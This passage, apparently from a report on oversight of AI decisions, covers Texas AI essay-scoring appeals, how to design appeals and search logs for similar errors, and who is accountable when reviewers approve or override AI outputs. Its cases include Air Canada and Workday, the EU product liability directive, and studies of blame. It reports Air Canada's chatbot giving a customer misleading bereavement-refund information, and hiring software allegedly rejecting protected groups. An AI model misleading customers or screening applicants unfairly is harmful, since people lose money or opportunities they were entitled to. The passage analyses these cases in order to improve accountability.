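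Districts choose which tests to send for rescoring, and they naturally choose the ones where the score looks too low for the pupil, so the results don't show that the engine gets a third of all its scores wrong. The state also charges a district $50 for each test whose score doesn't improve, and Dallas officials say this limited how many they sent.

Under the Texas rule, an appeal can raise a score but never lower it, so even balanced scoring would produce increases. Suppose a second reader would score 150 of 1,000 essays higher, 150 lower and the rest the same. The first scores are not too low on average, but if people rescored all 1,000 essays, 15% would go up and none would go down. Now suppose schools use their knowledge of their pupils to send only 300 essays, including 100 of the 150 that would go up. The success rate would be 33%, even though the original scoring is the same.

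State officials make the opposite mistake when they stress that the raised scores are a small share of all the tests. Nearly 6,200 increases among more than 3 million reading tests is about 0.2%, but this calculation counts every unappealed score as correct. Appeals alone can't show where the true figure lies between 0.2% and 35%. The random sample that Texas sends to human scorers is much better evidence, because nobody chooses which answers are included and the human score can be higher or lower than the original.

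The trend over time is just as hard to interpret. Between 2025 and 2026, the number of requests tripled and the success rate fell from 28% to about 21%. The scoring may have improved, or districts may have sent their most suspicious scores first and then worked down the list.

Of the more than 13,300 scores that Texas raised on appeal in 2026, people had originally assigned 42% and the scoring engine 58%. People score only about a quarter of the answers, so their scores were more likely than the engine's to go up on appeal. This doesn't show that either is the worse scorer, because Texas deliberately sends people many of the difficult answers.

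Appeals still help to find possible scoring errors. Selection and ordinary disagreement can't easily explain the third-grade results in Dallas, where nearly 40% of the tests rose by four points or more on a ten-point scale. Statewide, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that schools sent back. One possible cause is the simple rules that give some essays a zero without anyone reading them, since correcting a zero to a 5 would produce a jump that large.

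Wrong scores matter to pupils even when they are rare. Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas sent 59 tests back for rescoring in 2025, and 22 of the scores went up. Seven students went from failing to passing, which spared some of them a remedial English class. The results arrived weeks after the school year had ended. Wrong scores can also affect school ratings. The Austin Chronicle reports that after rescoring, 38 campuses in Arlington got higher ratings in December 2025, and some went from an F to a D.

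### Corrections that nobody has to request

Texas also corrects some scores without a request, though districts can still appeal. It automatically rescores essays when the pupil's result is near a performance boundary. After the first round, for the December 2025 tests, the Texas Education Agency (2026) promised districts a report with the original and new scores for every rescored essay. Although it covers only pupils near a boundary, such a report is better evidence than appeals of how often a second reading changes a score, because the essays were chosen by a rule, not by schools that suspected an error.

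The largest recent correction in Texas involved "text entry" answers, in which a student types a number, a word or a phrase, and not the essay engine. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that about 27,200 students gained credit after subject experts rescored these answers in the state's annual review of test scores. The increases affected 1.7% of more than 1.6 million exams and about twice as many students as successful appeals did that year. Nine campuses and five districts got better ratings.

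Schools could not have obtained these corrections through the normal appeal. The Texas Assessment Program's *Reporting Events* provides for rescoring short and extended written answers, but the Texas Education Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) lists text entry as a separate question type. Software usually marks text-entry answers by comparing them with a list of accepted answers. If the list leaves out a correct answer, every student who typed it loses the mark, and one expert who notices the omission can correct thousands of scores at once. Even the simplest automatic marking therefore needs review, although regulators such as Ofqual don't count it as AI.

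### Designing an appeal

The law often gives people a right to contest a decision but leaves the deployer to design much of the appeal. There are clear alternatives to Texas's choices, but each has a drawback.

| Choice | Texas rescoring requests | Alternative | Cost of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may appeal | Parents or districts, with the district submitting the request | The affected person directly, or an automatic second look at every fail | More cases to review |
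| Fee | $50 if the score doesn't improve | No fee | More weak appeals |
| Who reviews | A person | A new person who doesn't see the first score | A full reading each time |
| Can the score fall? | No | Yes | Some people with good cases won't risk it |
| Does one error start a search? | The state rescores all affected answers if monitoring shows a fault in the engine | A serious error found on appeal also starts a search | Staff time, and more corrections to explain |

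The fee discourages hopeless appeals, but it also makes corrections depend on money. At $50 each, the roughly 3,500 Dallas tests whose scores didn't improve in 2025 would have cost the district about $176,000, or $93 for every score that rose. Most parents at Thomas Jefferson have low incomes, and the principal, Ben Jones, doubts that they would risk $50 for a second opinion. An organisation that saves money by using AI could reasonably spend part of the saving on free appeals. Steve Beatty, president of New Jersey's largest teachers' union, wants a person to reassess the writing of any student who fails a section that AI scored, which would remove the need to appeal.

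Using a new reviewer is important whether the first decision came from software or a person. Someone who sees the original score tends to start from it. Even a new reviewer will repeat the mistake if they have to follow the same faulty rule, as the second Cigna doctor did.

It is harder to decide whether an appeal should be able to lower a score. In England, a review of a GCSE or A-level mark can lower it, which discourages speculative requests and corrects marks that are too high as well as those that are too low. But a student just above a grade boundary may be afraid to challenge a mark that is too low. If scores can only rise, as in Texas, students don't risk a lower score by appealing, but the corrections push up results overall, most of all in districts that appeal often. A compromise is to have the reviewer record the lower score but let the student keep the original. The state can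 then see how often the engine scores too high.

### Searching for similar errors

When an appeal succeeds, the deployer should find out whether the mistake was a single misjudgement or had a cause that could affect other people. This also answers the worry that one inexplicable mark would oblige an exam board to re-mark everything. With a good log, the search can usually be much smaller:

1. Identify what the wrong output has in common with others, such as the software version, the hour, the question or the rule that produced it.
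2. Use the log to list every output that shares that feature.
3. Have people check a random sample from the list.
4. If the sample contains the same error, review the whole list, correct the results and tell the people affected.

The second step makes the biggest difference. In Massachusetts, about one in 540 essays was scored wrongly (1,400 of 750,000), so a random sample of 300 would have missed them all more than half the time. Suppose the log had shown that the fault lasted one afternoon, when the engine scored 5,000 essays. More than a quarter of those scores would have been wrong, and a random sample of ten would have included at least one wrong score about 96% of the time.

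The same method works in business. If a customer complains that a chatbot promised a refund the company doesn't offer, staff can search the log for other conversations that contain the promise and contact those customers before they spend money relying on it. An employer that finds one applicant with a badly transcribed interview can list everyone whose recording went through the same version of the software. It should do so before it fills its interview places or deletes the recordings.

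## Who answers when a reviewer approves or overrides the AI

When an organisation searches its log after a successful appeal, it may find dozens of other people with the same wrong mark, refusal or refund. Someone then has to be accountable to them. Accountability can mean a duty to explain the decision, a duty to correct it, legal liability for the harm, or moral blame, and these often fall on different people.

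Suppose an AI gives 58 to an essay that deserved 68, and a lecturer approves the mark. The lecturer can best explain the mark, but once the results are out, perhaps only the examination board can change it. If the student sues, they will almost certainly sue the university, because employers generally have to pay for mistakes their staff make at work. And if the lecturer approved the mark without reading the essay because the head of department allowed only three minutes per essay, the head of department deserves much of the blame.

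### Four outcomes of a review

What each party answers for depends on whether the output was right and what the reviewer did with it.

| Outcome | Reviewer answers for | Deployer answers for | Provider answers for | Record that settles it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output approved | Missing what a careful person could have caught in the time | The result, the workload and the evidence on screen | Errors beyond those it told the deployer to expect | What the reviewer saw, the time spent and the caseload that day |
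| Wrong output overridden | The replacement decision | Looking for the same error elsewhere | Fixing the fault once it knows | Both decisions, the reason and the fault report |
| Right output overridden | Having a good reason | The result, and its guidance on overrides | Usually nothing, unless its display misled the reviewer | The reason written at the time, and a second reader's view |
| Wrong output that no one saw | Nothing | The routing rule | The fault, and any misleading confidence score | The rule, its test results and the name of whoever approved it |

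An error that a reviewer approved looks obvious afterwards because everyone knows where to look. A fairer way to judge the reviewer is to mix the same case into the work of ten other reviewers, with the same screen and the same amount of time. If seven of them also approve it, the fault lies mostly in the process rather than in one reviewer's carelessness.

Nobody complains when a reviewer catches a wrong output, so the matter usually ends there, but it shouldn't if the cause could affect other people. If a lecturer raises a mark from 58 to 68 because the AI missed the last page of the scan, the university still has to find out which other students' last pages it missed. The lecturer is also responsible for the new mark. If 68 is correct, raising the mark to 78 would be as wrong as leaving it at 58.

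A reviewer who overturns a correct output wasn't necessarily careless. For example, a claims handler may be convinced by a forged hospital letter and pay a claim that the software had correctly marked as fraudulent. In hiring, if software recommends a woman and a recruiter rejects her without giving a reason, the recommendation may become evidence against the employer in a legal dispute.

If no one reviewed an output, the deployer has no reviewer to hold responsible for it. Whoever chose to leave those outputs unchecked should be able to show how often the system was wrong in testing and how many people the remaining errors were likely to affect.

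### Air Canada's chatbot

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying the ticket. It also linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied within a week, but the airline refused to pay. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said Air Canada had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still left Moffatt to bear the cost.

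Moffatt took the case to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia. In the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply, and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually give C$670.88. The tribunal made two slips of C$10 in its addition, both at Moffatt's expense.)

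Lawyers often cite the ruling, but its reach is limited. Business Law Today points out that it is not a court decision. The tribunal also based it on negligence, finding that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot. A company would have a better defence if it could show that it had tested its chatbot against its refund policy and regularly read a sample of replies, though it might still choose to pay a claim of a few hundred dollars because contesting it would cost more.

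### Workday and the employers that use it

Air Canada denied responsibility for what the chatbot on its website told a customer. Responsibility is harder to assign for hiring software, because one company makes it and another uses it to decide who gets an interview.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday software. He says every one rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers. American discrimination law covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, and Mobley argues that Workday is such an agent.

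Chang's *Algorithm as Agent*, a Stanford Law Review essay, follows Mobley's case against Workday to spring 2026. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed claims that the software put protected groups at a disadvantage, whatever Workday intended. She wrote that the software, as Mobley described it, was "participating in the decisionmaking process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. A program that merely sorted applicants by date of birth on an employer's instructions would not make its supplier an agent. In May 2025 she provisionally let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group.

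The case is still at an early stage, and no court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone. Fellows (2026) reports in *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* that in mid-2026 the judge largely refused to dismiss the latest version of the claims. The law firm Duane Morris, however, describes that ruling as mainly procedural. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse to certify wider groups that might include millions. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

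In the dispute, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and says that recruiters and managers at each employer decide whom to reject. Chang argues that the vendor is an agent if recruiters almost never override its software's recommendations, because a recommendation then carries the weight of an automatic rejection, but not if they treat the recommendation as one factor among several. On this view, careless review by an employer increases the vendor's legal risk. It doesn't protect the employer either, because a biased recommendation can still be unlawful after a person has approved it.

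Chang's test also partly supports Workday. Recruiters at one company may follow every score while those at another ignore them, so the same product could make Workday an agent of the first company but not the second. This resembles Workday's argument that a court can only judge the question job by job. The applicants can reply that Workday's AI was used to score, sort, rank or screen all of them, and that the court has so far defined the group by that shared practice.

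Workday adds that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the people who joined. It says applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. Records showing which applicants the software scored, and whether a recruiter opened each applicant's file before rejecting them, would settle much of this argument.

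Some states have set rules without waiting for the outcome. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have defined an agent to include anyone who performs a function the employer traditionally performs, even through an automated system. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that, since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

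Applicants have also sued under consumer-report laws, which avoids the question of agency. In January 2026 a group brought such a suit against Eightfold, whose software recommends candidates for recruiters to review. These laws generally give people the right to see a report about them and dispute its contents. A rejected applicant might find that more useful than a damages claim, which can take years.

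### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for certain harm from defective products even if they were not negligent. It now expressly covers software. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text). The explanatory recitals in the adopted text of the same law, *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), class AI providers as manufacturers.

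Article 13 is the most important provision for human review. Under it, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced because someone else's act or omission also contributed to the harm. A provider therefore can't reduce a victim's compensation by arguing that the deployer's reviewer should have caught the error, though it may be able to recover some of the money from the deployer afterwards under national law.

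A deployer can also become a manufacturer if it develops a system for its own use, puts its own name on one it bought, or substantially modifies one and then puts it into service. An insurer that sells policies through another company's chatbot under its own brand should take legal advice on whether it counts as a manufacturer.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. A court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to hand over relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The defendant can rebut these presumptions with good records. Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the harm, the defect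 and who was responsible, so a company that deletes its logs after six months may not have the records it needs to defend itself.

The directive will still do little for most of the people in the cases above. Individuals can claim compensation under it for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data that they don't use for work. Financial loss, discrimination or a breach of privacy alone does not trigger liability. A student with a wrong mark, a rejected job applicant or a customer in Moffatt's position would have to rely on other laws. If an AI agent deleted a customer's family photographs and there was no free way to restore them, the customer might have a claim.

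Harmful advice from a chatbot is harder to classify. According to the recitals, software is a product but information is not. A provider could argue that a dangerous answer is just information, a claimant could reply that the software that produced it was defective, and courts will have to decide.

Each EU country also has to write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve countries had draft legislation and five had made no publicly known progress.

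### What a contract can shift

A provider and a deployer can agree by contract which of them ultimately pays. Chang notes that Workday already negotiates these terms, called indemnities, with its more than 10,000 business customers. But such a contract can't remove the rights of a student or applicant who never agreed to it. Under the EU directive, no contract term can limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. Similarly, an employer can't avoid its duties under discrimination law by requiring its software supplier to promise to be fair.

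An indemnity also protects a company only up to the amount the provider has agreed to pay and is able to pay. Suppose a company pays £40,000 a year for screening software, and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. If rejected applicants win £300,000, the company has to pay the other £260,000 itself, even if the software caused every error.

Contracts are often useful for securing information and control. An organization that deploys an AI system needs notice before the provider changes the model, access to the logs, help in finding everyone a fault affected, and the right to switch the system off without paying a penalty. Reed Smith advises companies to check that their contracts say who must supply safety updates and who must provide the information needed to defend a claim. Without such terms, a university could owe a student an explanation but have no contractual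 right to the information it needs from its supplier.

### The moral crumple zone

The law usually makes the organisation pay, but colleagues, newspapers and disciplinary panels may still blame the reviewer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand.

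Elish describes where blame tends to fall, while *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) sets out a widely held philosophical view of where it ought to fall. On this view, a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they understood the situation well enough and their actions helped to cause it. To be responsible for an AI system's error, a reviewer would need to understand what was going wrong and have a real chance of preventing it.

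Suppose a reviewer has to clear 300 insurance claims in a seven-hour day, or 84 seconds each. That is enough time to read about 336 words of each 1,000-word file. The reviewer could read about 100 files properly and approve the other 200 unread, or skim a third of every file. Either way, the reviewer doesn't understand most of the claims. The reviewer also has little influence over the decisions. If overriding the AI takes three minutes, each override uses up the time for two other claims.

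This reviewer is in a moral crumple zone if the company blames them for a wrongly refused claim. They are still responsible for mistakes anyone could catch in 84 seconds, such as the wrong name on a letter. They are also lying if they sign a statement that they read the whole file when they didn't. If they see that the job is impossible, they should tell someone, as long as it is safe to do so.

The manager is still responsible for deciding that one person should clear 300 claims a day, even though the manager never saw this claim and the software's developers didn't know about it. The manager could have done the same arithmetic and changed the number, so they had both understanding of that decision and influence over it. Similarly, a provider that knows its system often misreads scanned letters and doesn't tell its customers is responsible for keeping quiet.

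Reviewers can also use the idea of a crumple zone as an excuse. If a reviewer had ten minutes per claim, the full file and a manager who welcomed overrides, they chose to skim, and their lack of understanding doesn't excuse them. *Don't blame me* also warns about pseudo-choices, where a reviewer formally has options but none that could prevent the harm. For example, a reviewer has only a pseudo-choice if a manager always reverses their overrides, even if the override button is easy to find.

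### How AI support changes blame

Faas and colleagues tested how restricting people's choices affects how responsible they feel. They asked 274 people to supervise a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the participant's group, an AI system blocked none, two, four or five of the six possible actions as unsafe. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

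People whom the AI left with one action felt less responsible than those left with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly. The group with one action also made the best decisions, while reducing the options from six to two did not significantly improve accuracy. In this experiment, the AI therefore improved performance only when it left people no choice. An organisation might reasonably accept that for safety, but it should then stop saying that the person decides. The experiment used online participants and a drone that couldn't hurt anyone, and it measured how responsible people felt, which may differ from how responsible they were.

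People don't seem to excuse someone much for following AI advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), participants divided responsibility between an adviser and the person who followed the advice. When the advice was selfish, the adviser's responsibility score averaged 37.8 for a human and 35.7 for an AI, a statistically significant but tiny difference. A reviewer who cites an AI's recommendation may shift slightly less blame than one who cites a colleague's.

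Departing from AI advice can look worse than following it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, gave 2,808 people in the United States and Germany a story about a cancer patient harmed by her chemotherapy. The AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. These are the average ratings from the 1,202 American laypeople, who stood in for a jury:

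| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

For the same dose and the same harm, agreeing with the AI raised ratings by about 0.4 points. Giving the standard dose raised them by about 0.3. The German results were less uniform, but German doctors and laypeople also thought that rejecting the AI's standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it. If an AI system usually recommends standard practice, most overrides will reject standard advice, and those overrides got the lowest ratings in all three groups. The differences are modest, though, and they come from ratings of short stories rather than court verdicts.

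Reviewers could therefore have some reason to fear the consequences of an override. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, three of the 20 professionals interviewed worried about the legal implications of not following an AI recommendation. Two others thought AI tools could help them document and defend their decisions. Doctors in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence* were also wary of legal risk when they disagreed with the AI, but one psychiatrist expected to be at fault for trusting the machine if a patient died. Fear of blame could lead a reviewer either to accept the AI's output or to override it. These interviews show that the fear exists, but they didn't measure whether it reduces overrides.

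An employer can at least avoid making approval the safer option. If a manager questions all 20 of a reviewer's overrides in a month and none of the 980 approvals, the reviewer will soon learn to approve. Checking the 20 overrides and 20 randomly chosen approvals would remove that incentive and find more of the errors that matter.

### An allocation for university marking

Suppose a university department uses AI to propose marks for 600 essays a term. It could divide the duties like this:

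| Duty | Who has it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Set the routing | Director of assessment | Every essay goes to a lecturer, and a random 10% also go to a second marker who sees neither mark |
| Override a mark | The lecturer | On any essay, without permission, with a one-sentence reason |
| Suspend the system | Module leader for one module, director for all | Immediately, but only the director can restart it, after a test |
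| Explain the mark | The lecturer, or the module leader if the lecturer has left | By referring to the essay, not to the software |
| Correct the mark | Examination board | It also decides whether to search for similar errors |
| Pay any compensation | The university | It then recovers what it can from the provider |

The director sets the routing because the director controls staff time. At 20 minutes per essay, the lecturers need 200 hours. If the department can spare only 100, the director has to find more markers, delay the results or set fewer essays. Otherwise each lecturer has to decide alone which essays to skim, and will probably get the blame for choosing badly.

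The power to suspend the system needs a similar calculation. Suppose a module leader finds a serious fault with 200 essays still to mark and the examination board due to meet in three days. If marking by hand takes 25 minutes per essay, the staff need another 83 hours, so the module leader will be under strong pressure to keep the system running. The board should agree in advance to postpone the results if the module leader suspends the system.

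A student who asks about a mark should have one person to contact. That person can consult the provider but shouldn't send the student there, because the duty to mark the essay properly belongs to the university, not the provider.

### An allocation for a claims team

An insurer can divide the duties differently, because refusing a valid claim harms the customer, while paying an invalid one mainly costs the company money. Suppose software assesses 1,000 claims a week and recommends paying 750 and refusing 250.

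| Duty | Who has it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Set the routing | Head of claims | All recommended refusals and all payments over £5,000 go to a handler, with 50 random smaller payments |
| Override a recommendation | The handler | Alone up to £5,000; above that, a senior handler decides within one working day |
| Suspend the system | Team leader on duty | Immediately; the head of claims restarts it after checking a sample |
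| Explain the decision | The handler, whose name is on the letter | By citing the policy term and the evidence |
| Correct the decision | A complaints officer who had no part in it | With authority to order payment |
| Pay any compensation | The insurer | It then recovers what it can from the provider |

(For health claims in California, a licensed clinician would have to make any refusal on medical grounds.)

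The random check on smaller payments is mainly meant to find customers who got too little. They may never complain, because they received some money and may not know what the policy entitled them to.

If a refusal takes 20 minutes to review, a large payment 30 and a small one 10, and there are 40 large payments, the team needs about 112 hours a week, or four handlers each spending 28 hours on reviews. With only three handlers, the time for each refusal falls to about 13 minutes. The head of claims may decide that 13 minutes is enough, but should record that decision and test it with seeded errors. If the handlers then miss mistakes they would have caught in 20 minutes, the head of claims is responsible for those mistakes.
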